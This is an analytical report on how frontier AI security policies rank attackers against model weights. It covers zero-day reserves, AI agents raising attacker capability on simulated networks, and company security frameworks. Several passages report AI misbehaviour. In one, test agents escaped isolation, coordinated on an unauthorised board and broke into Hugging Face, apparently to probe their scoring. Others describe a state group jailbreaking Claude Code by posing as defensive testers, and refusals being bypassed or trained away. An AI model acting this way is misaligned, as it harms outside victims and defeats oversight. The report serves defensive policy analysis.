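The best threshold is the one that makes V largest. Suppose a die roll sets each year's stakes, with P at 0.8 and S at 0.4. If the attacker acts on a 3 or higher, p is 2/3 and G is 4.5, so V is 3 ÷ 0.52, or 5.77. The last column of the table applies the same formula to stakes that double with each number on the die (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32). Axelrod and Iliev think such skewed stakes are closer to those in international affairs, where the biggest events matter far more than typical ones.

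| Lowest roll on which the attacker acts | Chance of acting each year | Value, ordinary stakes | Value, doubling stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5.47 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 83% | 5.75 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 67% | **5.77** | 19.2 |
| 4 | 50% | 5.43 | **20.3** |
| 5 | 33% | 4.58 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 17% | 2.94 | 15.7 |

Skewed stakes and higher persistence make it worth waiting longer to use a tool. Higher stealth makes it worth waiting less, because an attacker who is unlikely to lose the tool by using it has less reason to hold it back. Waiting gains nothing when the stakes never change. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals who live off stolen card details, who should use a tool as soon and for as long as they can.

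An easier way in also weakens the case for using an exploit, because the exploit is worth only what it adds. Suppose the die shows 6 but guessing a password has a 70 percent chance of getting the same files. The exploit then adds only 1.8 (30 percent of 6), well below the ordinary threshold of 3. The service should try the password and save the exploit, provided most other targets don't offer such an easy way in.

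Stuxnet fits the model. It combined four zero-days, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers worked hard on stealth, making centrifuges speed up in short bursts while the control panel showed nothing unusual. It went undetected for 17 months. The stakes for its makers were very high. All three factors favoured early use, and Stuxnet was apparently used early.

Analysts usually estimate stealth and persistence after the event, however, which makes it easy to fit the model to almost any decision. States also don't always wait for high stakes. Axelrod and Iliev describe years of Chinese industrial espionage in which the stakes were moderate and victims often discovered the attacks. They suggest that China expected its tools to expire soon or many victims not to notice. A state that behaves like this may be holding little back.

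### How long zero-days stay secret

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) estimates how long exploits last, using data covering 2002 to 2016 on more than 200 exploits from a private group it calls BUSBY. It counts an exploit as lasting until its flaw is publicly discovered. The average was 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84 years. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76 percent of the stockpile in a typical year and about 40 percent over the 14 years.

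A flaw's severity made no difference to how long it lasted, according to The Intercept (2017). Ablon and Bogart found no other trait that predicted how long a flaw lasted, though their sample may have been too small to reveal one.

If exploits last 6.9 years on average and are discovered at a constant rate, about 87 percent survive any given year. Judging by the yearly discovery figure, about 94 percent do. At either survival rate, with doubling stakes and stealth still at 0.4, the best policy is to act only when the stakes reach 16 or 32. A state following it would leave the exploit unused in two years out of three.

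The estimate has weaknesses. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the dataset is small and may not be typical. The data also measure how often flaws become public, not how often a rival agency finds them in secret, and they omit some newer exploits that BUSBY considered too sensitive to share. They end in March 2016, and if people have since become faster at finding flaws, exploits persist for less time and states should use them sooner. Exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, so a service that depends on vendors has less reason to wait.

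Keeping a reserve in working order is expensive. A later RAND cost study estimated that a programme to maintain at least five working cyber weapons would cost between $125 million and $375 million over five years. If the programme maintained exactly five, that would be $5 million to $15 million per weapon each year, at least five times the OC3 ceiling for a whole operation. Ablon and Bogart thought that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. Keeping a stock of exploits up to date for years may therefore be a sign of a top state, though owning a single exploit is not.

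### A guessed password at Microsoft

On 12 January 2024 Microsoft detected intruders in its corporate systems. It identified them as Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments consider part of Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) sets out what happened, beginning in late November 2023:

1. The group tried a few likely passwords on a small number of accounts, through ordinary home internet connections so that the attempts would not stand out. One worked, on an old test account without multifactor authentication.
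2. From there it took over an old test application that still had wide permissions in Microsoft's corporate environment.
3. It created new applications of its own and used the old one to give them access to staff mailboxes.

Microsoft (2024) first reported that Midnight Blizzard had copied emails from senior leaders and from cybersecurity and legal staff, initially to find out what Microsoft knew about the group. Microsoft said then that it had no evidence that the group had accessed source code. By 8 March, Microsoft had reported in a new post, quoted in *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard* (Dissent, 2024), that the group was using information from the stolen emails to gain further access and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems.

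The first step, guessing a password, needed no secret tool, and multifactor authentication, an SL1 measure, would probably have stopped it. The later steps required a good knowledge of Microsoft's cloud products. The group could do much more. PC Gamer's *Microsoft says 'Russian state-sponsored' hackers gained access* names it as the suspect in the SolarWinds supply chain attack of 2020. An analyst who judged the group only by how it got into Microsoft would have rated it as less capable than the SolarWinds attack, about three years earlier, suggested.

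### What an easy break-in proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why the demotion would be a mistake. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. If the two chances are equal, the odds don't change.

Suppose that analysts think there is a 60 percent chance that a service has advanced tools. With invented chances for each observation, their estimate changes as follows:

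| What the analysts see | Chance if it has the tools | Chance if it doesn't | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door open, service guesses a password | 95% | 95% | 60% |
| The same, but a service with better tools sometimes prefers them | 75% | 95% | 54% |
| Door closed, service gives up | 50% | 95% | 44% |
| Door closed, service uses an unknown exploit | 50% | 5% | 94% |

The first row assumes that a state would always use an easy way in, whatever other capabilities it had. The second is more realistic, because an advanced tool is sometimes harder to detect than a password. Even then, one easy break-in should only slightly change an estimate of the state's capability. Attacks reveal more when the easy way in is blocked. A Russian group stopped by multifactor authentication in Washington got in through a neighbour's Wi-Fi, which revealed an ability that would have stayed hidden if a password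 had worked.

An observed attack shows the minimum an attacker could do at the time. The attacker may have been capable of more, and later, simpler attacks don't lower that minimum. It can go out of date, though, as makers fix flaws in their products and the attacker's staff leave.

An attacker's past incidents set a lower limit on its capability, and how far that limit falls below the truth depends on the kind of attacker. Criminals with steady stakes have little reason to save their best tools, so their record should show most of what they can do, while states facing rare, very high stakes have good reason to hold theirs back. A ranking based on incidents compares nearly all of a gang's capability with only part of a state's, so Cl0p, which used zero-days, can appear more capable than a Russian spy agency that guessed passwords.

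### Evidence that a reserve exists

None of this shows that any state has a large reserve. The best evidence comes from leaks, a few late discoveries and people with access to secrets.

The count of 231 American operations in 2011 came from a classified budget that Edward Snowden leaked. The Japan Times' *Secret documents detail U.S. war in cyberspace* (2013) also describes GENIE, a $652 million project that used implants, hidden programs that wait for instructions, to put foreign networks secretly under US control. Business Recorder reports a projection of at least 85,000 implants by the end of 2013, up from about 21,200 in 2008. These implants are a reserve of access, since a service that is already inside a network can decide later how to use it. The figures are more than a decade old, though, and a count of implants doesn't show how many could reach a well-defended target. States also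 hold tools in reserve, and the Shadow Brokers' files were a sample of these.

Operation Triangulation, the campaign against Kaspersky's staff, is a clear example of an advanced attack that stayed hidden. It began with an invisible iMessage that the phone's owner did not have to open, then used four zero-days, one of which relied on an undocumented hardware feature of Apple's chips. Kaspersky traced the earliest infections to 2019, so the campaign ran for about four years before it was discovered, part of that time against a company that specializes in finding such attacks. This one discovery doesn't show how many similar campaigns remain undetected.

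Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check this, and people who work on secret threats may overrate those threats. But the experts were reporting what they had seen, not guessing at what might exist.

States can also build a reserve by means that money alone can't buy. In their talk *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav and Nevo describe a Chinese law that requires anyone with a presence in the country to report newly found zero-days to the government quickly, and say that the government passes them to its own hackers. Nevo also recalls that states had been reading computers' stray emissions since the Second World War, about four decades before a researcher published the method in 1985. He infers that states probably have other methods that nobody outside knows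 about. These examples may exaggerate the usual lead, as APT31's quick copying of an Equation Group exploit suggests.

### Whether anything could count against a hidden reserve

A sceptic can fairly object that any record of attacks is consistent with a secret reserve, because a state that doesn't attack with advanced tools could be saving them. A security team could cite such a reserve to justify any budget.

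The objection works against a vague claim that states have unknown powers, which rules nothing out and so should not move a budget. A specific claim does make predictions. If a service has tools that beat SL4 defences, and saves them for high stakes, they should sometimes appear when the stakes are high and the easy routes are closed. Several kinds of evidence would count against it:

- A state at war, or with some other urgent need, fails repeatedly against well-defended targets and never tries anything new.
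- Leaked toolkits and the accounts of defectors turn out to contain mostly public exploits.
- Defenders search their old logs whenever a new flaw comes to light, and rarely find that a state had already used it.
- A government team with secret tools tests an SL4 system and can't get in.

If defenders notice no use of advanced tools, that is weak evidence that a service doesn't have them. Suppose that a service with such tools would use them on a company's industry one year in three, and that defenders would notice one use in ten. If the service has the tools, the chance that defenders notice nothing in ten years is about 71 percent. Ten years without a detection would lower the analysts' estimate that the service has the tools from 60 to about 52 percent.

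A reserve also can't justify unlimited spending, because the state has to be willing to use it on this particular model. Suppose that a theft would do $5 billion of damage, that there is a 5 percent chance the state would use its reserve on the model, and that an upgrade would stop half of such attempts. If the reserve certainly exists, the upgrade is worth $125 million. If there is a 60 percent chance that it exists, the upgrade is worth $75 million. Anyone who wants to spend more has to argue that the model is more valuable or more attractive to the state, and others can examine those claims.

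### What the reserve means for the tiers

The capability that states hold in reserve is a good reason to keep a separate top tier. RAND's OC4 and OC5 can describe the same intelligence service, and the threshold in Axelrod and Iliev's model explains why it might behave so differently in each. When the stakes are below the threshold, the service uses easy ways in and tools it can replace. Above it, the service uses methods that few defenders have seen, perhaps with no warning from earlier attacks. As a model becomes more valuable, the stakes could cross the threshold without any change in the developer's logs.

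Past incidents are a much weaker basis for ranking. A developer can't conclude from them that a state with a record of simple attacks belongs in a lower tier, or that a state caught using better tools is more capable than another. The state that was caught may only be more careless, or more willing to use its best tools. RAND's definitions of OC4 and OC5 avoid this error by relying on people, money and infrastructure, which analysts can estimate from budgets and staff numbers even when they can't see the tools.

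## AI tools and the capability of less skilled attackers

The headcounts and dollar figures in RAND's categories are practical to use because analysts can estimate a state's staff and budget from outside. But they are meaningful only while the same number of people and dollars provides roughly the same capability. AI agents are changing this by doing work for which attackers used to need skilled colleagues. An agent is a program in which a language model runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next step.

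### What ten professionals can do

The ten professionals of OC3 would put in about 6,400 working hours over four months. If agents take over a share *a* of the work, and human hours are the only limit, the same team can complete 1 ÷ (1 − *a*) times as much. It can do twice as much with half the work automated, and five times as much with 80 percent automated. Two people could therefore do the original work of ten at 80 percent automation, and one person, the headcount of OC2, could do it at 90 percent.

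The formula overestimates how much agents help attackers, because some steps don't speed up with more labour. Attackers still have to wait for an employee to open a message, and someone has to catch the agents' mistakes. But the formula counts only hours, so it leaves out the skill that agents supply and their operator lacks.

As AI tools improve, it matters more each year whether OC3 is defined by resources or by capabilities. If OC3 continues to mean ten professionals, someone has to keep revising the experts' scores and the SL3 controls based on them. If it means what ten professionals could do in 2024, the controls can stay the same, but the number of attackers who qualify keeps rising. A developer that built SL3 from the 2024 scores and still thinks of OC3 as a ten-person gang has neither updated its controls nor accounted for the additional attackers.

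### How fast task length is growing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of the hacking tasks that a model can finish alone, based on how long a human expert would need. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested ten security professionals for comparison, separately estimated a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024.

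Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. If either trend continued, a scale rescored every two years would be out by a factor of 8 on the slower trend, or about 34 on the faster one, by the end of each interval.

AISI's figures have several weaknesses. It timed human experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them, so the test can no longer show how far ahead those models are. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what a model can do with more tokens.

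The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and even an OC1 amateur has more time than that, so these results are weak evidence about whether agents can replace months of OC3 labour. They do suggest that amateurs, who lacked expert skill, can increasingly buy it cheaply for short jobs.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Real attacks chain many short tasks together, so AISI also builds whole networks for models to attack. One, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10.

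With only ten attempts, chance would give the newer version a lead that large nearly one time in five even if the two versions were equally good. Its success on a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is better evidence that it had improved.

Neither network had active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but AISI couldn't say how the model would do against well-defended ones. It then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in.

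| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

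AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* appeared on 1 December 2026. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate account systems for its corporate, management and research networks. The models had to gain administrator control of the research network. The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and exclude one GPT-6 Astra run that an unrelated fault cut short.

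According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, RAND's $1,000 limit for amateurs would pay for five complete attacks, and its $10,000 limit for a lone professional would pay for 59.

An amateur could not simply buy those attacks, though, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated security software protected the machines, but nobody was watching the network or responding, and AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they worked badly in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, although the models still had no login.

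AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading them as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. These statements are compatible because the results show the minimum the models can do inside a network like the one tested, but they don't set a minimum for an attacker's chances against a company with a good security team.

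Because of the configuration error, the test is most relevant to attackers who already have some access, such as an employee or someone who has bought a foothold from an access broker. They start about where the models did and probably have a login too. In the earlier comparison of five attackers, the insider researcher had the best access and the worst hacking skill. An agent would supply that skill, making the insider, the hardest attacker to rank, considerably more dangerous. A thief would still have to find the weights and copy them out, getting past controls that Zero Energy did not test, such as SL3's restricted interface.

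Results on real products are less dramatic. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside evaluator's tests of the model on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra found and exploited several zero-days, but it left most of the Medium and Hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top category, Elite. RAND's list of seven attack methods that might change very rapidly did not include finding or exploiting software flaws, yet Astra did both.

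### Restricted models and open ones

The developers of the strongest cyber models limit who can use them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities under its safety framework (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full abilities (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

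Restrictions on closed models delay attackers only until open-weight models reach similar capability. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and train away its refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If the length of the tasks that frontier models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model 4 to 7 months behind can handle tasks between a third and just over half as long.

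Safeguards hardly hindered these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again. The open models also cost less to run. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At that last price, an amateur could make about 840 runs for $1,000, but DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that range than an older, mid-ranking closed model, and repeating an attempt that stalls at the same step every time doesn't help much.

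AISI's two models came out before any open model could match Mythos Preview. The institute cautioned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat such a jump. If they do, and the lag stays at 4 to 7 months, criminals will get each new level of skill within a year of it first appearing, much less time than it takes to build SL5.

Restrictions may help preserve the order of the tiers in the meantime, since a state can steal a restricted model or train its own while a gang has to wait, but they don't do so reliably. The Discord group that used a contractor's login to reach Mythos Preview had, for about two weeks, a better hacking model than most governments were allowed to use. Restriction also makes the weights more attractive to steal, and whoever steals a strong cyber model can use it in the next theft.

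### AI in real attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code agent to attack about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The operators got Claude to cooperate by telling it that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. The formula above implies that each operator did the work of five to ten people. The true gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims.

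Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls this the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. It adds that suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. Booz Allen is a consultancy that urges the US to invest more in offensive AI, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

Criminals have used AI too. In August 2025 Anthropic described a seller of ransomware who apparently could not have written it without Claude, and who charged other criminals $400 to $1,200 for a copy. The closest thing to a public case of criminals finding new flaws with AI is the exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI for a wide-scale attack. It isn't clear whether AI also found the flaw or only helped write the exploit.

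Reports of AI-assisted attacks rose sharply in late 2026. The targets included the Canadian government, the European Commission and the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. Publicity may explain part of the rise, because victims who have just read about AI attacks are more likely to look for one. The count also doesn't separate amateurs from states, as a ranking of attackers would need to.

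### Whether weak or strong attackers gain most

One prediction, called compression, is that weak attackers gain most from AI because it gives them skills that strong attackers already had. The opposite prediction, amplification, is that states gain most because they can combine AI with staff, access and secrecy, which cannot be downloaded.

In a 2024 assessment, the NCSC forecast that AI would help every kind of attacker, but unevenly. In 2025, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, it singled out "highly capable state actors" as the ones able to make the most advanced use of AI. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that in November 2026 the agency named China as best placed to use AI against British infrastructure. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, also said that AI had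 not created new attacks but let attackers exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale. The ability to exploit weaknesses at that scale helps any attacker who can run a scanner, including less skilled ones.

A small calculation with invented figures shows why both predictions can look right. Suppose that stealing a developer's weights takes two software steps and one step that AI can't do, such as getting a recruit hired, and that AI raises everyone's chance of success at each software step to 90 percent.

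| | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|
| Each software step, before AI | 30% | 80% |
| Each software step, with AI | 90% | 90% |
| Recruit hired | 10% | 60% |
| Whole theft, before AI | 0.9% | 38.4% |
| Whole theft, with AI | 8.1% | 48.6% |

The gap between the state's chance and the group's narrows in relative terms, which looks like compression, but widens in percentage points, as amplification predicts. The group's chance rises ninefold and the state's by about a quarter, but the state gains 10 percentage points to the group's 7 and still has the higher chance.

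Under compression, attackers keep the same order but the lower tiers merge, so a company that chose SL2 because it expected only lone professionals to attack faces attackers whose capabilities are closer to a gang's. Under amplification, the lower security levels protect better than they do under compression, but SL4 may no longer stop the standard operations of leading states. Neither effect reverses the order unless attackers have very unequal access to AI.

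AI tools should also erode some boundaries between attacker categories faster than others. In RAND's scores, at least five of the eight methods that separate states from criminals, such as armed break-in and placing a recruit, depend on people, physical presence or political power, and AI agents add little to any of them. The boundaries between amateurs, lone professionals and gangs depend much more on software skill, so they are probably the ones becoming outdated.

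The most direct test would be to give the same model to novices, people as skilled as experienced criminals, and state-trained teams, and measure how much each group improved against a defended network. AISI did not measure how much its models help a human attacker, but it noted that a person steering the agent could improve the results. An expert presumably steers better than a novice, which favours amplification on hard targets. Compression would gain support if people with no record of hacking began breaking into companies that used to require a skilled team, or if criminals got results like Zero Energy's from open models within months of a frontier model. So far, the best-documented campaign was run by a state, and the attacker who most clearly depended on AI was a seller of unremarkable ransomware.

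### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that intruders had attacked it between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traced the attack to OpenAI's own agents, which were being tested for their hacking ability. According to Booz Allen, the agents discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's live network without human direction.

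METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated the episode. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test's scoring system worked.

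This operation falls below the bottom of RAND's scale by headcount, because no person was attacking anyone. Nobody had set aside a budget for it or had access to Hugging Face beforehand either. Its capability still puts it at OC3 or above, because it used new flaws and hundreds of agents working in parallel for three days. The scale can therefore classify the attack after it has happened.

The scale would not have helped Hugging Face predict the attack, because there was no human attacker whose interest the company could have estimated. The agents targeted Hugging Face because of how someone else had set up a test. Deterrence also fails because, in the earlier formula for cost per theft, an agent loses nothing from exposure and another company pays the bill.

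This break-in is relevant to ranking attackers, although one could reasonably exclude it as an accident at OpenAI. It was as real for the victim as a criminal break-in, and most of the same defences would have applied. Such accidents also matter to a developer guarding its own weights, because its test agents start inside the company. They combine an insider's position with a gang's technical skill, which RAND assigns to two different kinds of attacker in OC3.

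Many insider controls would miss a threat from the developer's own AI agents. A program that looks for staff with debts or grievances, for example, would find neither in an agent. Limits on outgoing data and a restricted interface to the weights work on both software and staff, and a developer running strong agents needs them even if no gang or state has taken an interest in its model. It should set those controls according to the ability of the most capable agent it runs, regardless of how it assesses the threat from human attackers.

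## How policies name attackers, and other ways to define levels

Company safety policies and the European Union's code of practice start from human attackers, and they put a ranking of attackers to practical use. Such policies pair two scales, one for how dangerous a model is and one for who must not be able to steal it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the February 2026 announcement of a rewrite, says the company's original approach was to require stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain capability level. To tell the security team how strict the safeguards must be, policies usually name an attacker.

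### Whom the policies cover

Anthropic names attackers in two places, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge how much the company has promised. Its plan for current models rests on AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of protections that it introduced with Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The test in the policy then in force was whether those protections left the weights "highly protected against non-state attackers". The policy covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It left out states that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten non-state groups with resources or backing like a state's.

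The standard only partly covered insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic widened its exclusion from highly sophisticated insiders working for a state to all sophisticated insiders. "Sophisticated" had more to do with access than with skill, because Anthropic promised to deal with "basic" insider risk, which it defined as risk from people without access to the systems that process the weights. An indebted engineer with a login to those systems therefore seems to have fallen outside the standard, even if they were a poor hacker. Outside readers have disagreed about whether the excluded insiders include staff at the cloud companies that host Claude.

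In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections but does not repeat the list of attackers. Its public roadmap, updated in October 2026, says that Anthropic hopes to stay highly protected against "most attackers' attempts" to steal weights but cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. "Most attackers" is a weak standard if it means a majority of individual attackers, since most are amateurs.

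The second place is a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. They name stronger attackers as models become more dangerous:

- For models that help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, developers should protect against individuals and fairly small teams.
- For models that could replace the rare experts needed to invent such weapons, they should protect against well-resourced groups, which Anthropic thinks would probably take security roughly in line with RAND's SL4.
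- For models that could automate the work of large research teams, they should protect against teams backed by top-tier states, again at roughly SL4, and against malicious insiders up to and including the chief executive.

Naming an attacker can obscure the choice of level, as the last recommendation shows. RAND designed SL4 for the standard operations of leading states and SL5 for their top priorities. A model that could replace an AI company's research staff would probably be a top priority for any state that wanted one, which points to SL5. Anthropic may have chosen SL4 partly because it is feasible. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks, which SL5 requires, were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes of isolated research environments, though without matching physical security, and planned to run some models in isolated environments in the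 near future.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's numbered levels and adds one of its own. "Security Level 2+" is SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, such as a dedicated insider risk team and round-the-clock incident response. DeepMind recommends it for models that could substantially help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for models that could replace any team of its AI researchers. DeepMind accepts that states might want a model that is good at hacking, but argues that automated defence could limit the damage from a theft and that higher security would hold back innovation too much.

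DeepMind does not mention suppliers in its extra measures. RAND's SL2 includes a review of vendors' security, but DeepMind says in a footnote that it follows the goals of RAND's levels, not the specific controls, so the review doesn't automatically apply to DeepMind.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve company policies, including version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. OpenAI's framework describes the security for a "High" capability model mainly by area of control, such as access management, software supply chains and independent audits, and does not sort attackers into tiers.

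The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security commitments require each developer to write down which attackers its defences should stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders, and any others the developer expects. The code counts a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, which fits the Hugging Face break-in better than any list of human attackers would.

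| Policy | Attackers covered | Attackers left out | Insiders working for a state | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 as defined in 2025 | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, untargeted state programmes | States that target the company, about ten state-like groups, sophisticated insiders | Excluded | Planned checks on outside software and hardware |
| Anthropic, advice to the industry on models that automate research | Everyone, including teams backed by top-tier states | Members of a credible safety regime | Covered | Controls on outside software, to a high standard |
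| Google DeepMind, Security Level 2+ | Insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers | Well-resourced states, in effect | Not mentioned | Not among the added measures |
| OpenAI, version 2 | No tiers | None by name | Not singled out | Software supply chain controls |
| EU code | Non-state outsiders, insiders, others the developer expects | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | A register of every place that holds the weights |

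None of the four provides for a state and a criminal group attacking together. Anthropic's phrase "backed by top-tier states" comes closest. It would cover a gang that a state supports, but probably not one that only sells its access to a state.

### From a covered attacker to a safe model

A company that describes its weights as protected against criminals but not against states is usually taken to mean something like this:

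1. The defences hold against whatever criminal groups can do.
2. They may fail against certain means, such as an unknown chain of exploits or a recruited administrator.
3. Only states have those means.
4. So criminals will not get the weights.

The third step fails because it is a claim about tools and access, while "state" and "criminal" describe who is using them. Criminals have used Coruna, a kit they apparently could not have built, and a small online group reached a restricted model with a contractor's login. When a criminal gets the excluded tools or access, the first step fails too, because it was true only of criminals without them.

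The 2025 definition of ASL-3 shows how easily a definition can confuse who attackers are with what they can use. It excluded non-state groups able to develop new attack chains that use zero-days. Read literally, a gang that bought such a chain still counted as an ordinary criminal group, against which Anthropic was aiming for high protection. Anthropic would have had to defend against the same exploit whether the gang had developed it or bought it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives a newer example of different attackers sharing the same means. Over six months, the company disrupted cyber operations in which suspected state groups, profit-seeking criminals and politically motivated individuals all used Claude.

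DeepMind's case for Security Level 2+ on weapons of mass destruction partly depends on a related assumption, that whoever steals a model will also be the one who misuses it. DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with these weapons have low to medium resources, and are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of RAND's OC3. But they could also get the model from a more capable thief. Suppose they have a 1 percent chance a year of stealing the weights themselves, stronger attackers have a 20 percent chance, and one in ten of those stronger thefts ends with a copy published or sold. The weak group's chance of getting the model second-hand is then 2 percent a year, twice its chance of stealing it.

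These numbers are invented, and the answer depends on how often thieves pass copies on. A state has good reasons to keep a stolen model secret. If fewer than one in twenty thefts by stronger attackers led to a leak, direct theft would be the larger risk and DeepMind's reasoning would be reasonably sound.

Anthropic's reason for excluding sophisticated insiders has a similar weakness. In its 2025 notes, it argued that the harm it feared from weapons-related models came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's refusals) than through theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal the weights. But a single employee could publish them, so the small number of possible thieves doesn't limit how many people could misuse the model. Anthropic may still have been right that jailbreaks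 were the bigger risk, since there are very few known leaks of frontier weights.

A company can legitimately choose not to defend against some attackers, because no developer can defend against all of them. Openly admitting that it has not paid to stop top state operations is more useful than silence. But it is a mistake to treat the exclusion as harmless because the excluded attackers seem unlikely to attack. Anthropic's industry recommendations could lead to a similar mistake. They would let developers stop treating each other as threats to their weights if they all belonged to a credible safety regime. An intelligence service might respect such an agreement while a contractor that normally works for it kept stealing for other customers.

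### Four other ways to write a level

A level could list what the attacker has instead of naming the attacker. It might specify, for example, "up to ten skilled people for four months, $1 million, one exploit for which no fix exists, and one valid login belonging to an employee or a supplier." Without their titles, RAND's definitions come close to this, but they list money, people and infrastructure more fully than things an attacker might buy or be given. Listing both would also settle whether resources or capabilities decide the category.

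A list of attack methods has to be kept up to date. One written in 2024 would not have included an AI agent that can take over a simulated company for $168. Anthropic now declines to list controls for future models because it found such lists "overly rigid", and prefers to specify what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument should address. A list of attack methods would probably have the same problem. Attackers could also use a detailed public list to learn what the developer hasn't prepared for. Anthropic already withholds parts of its roadmap for that reason.

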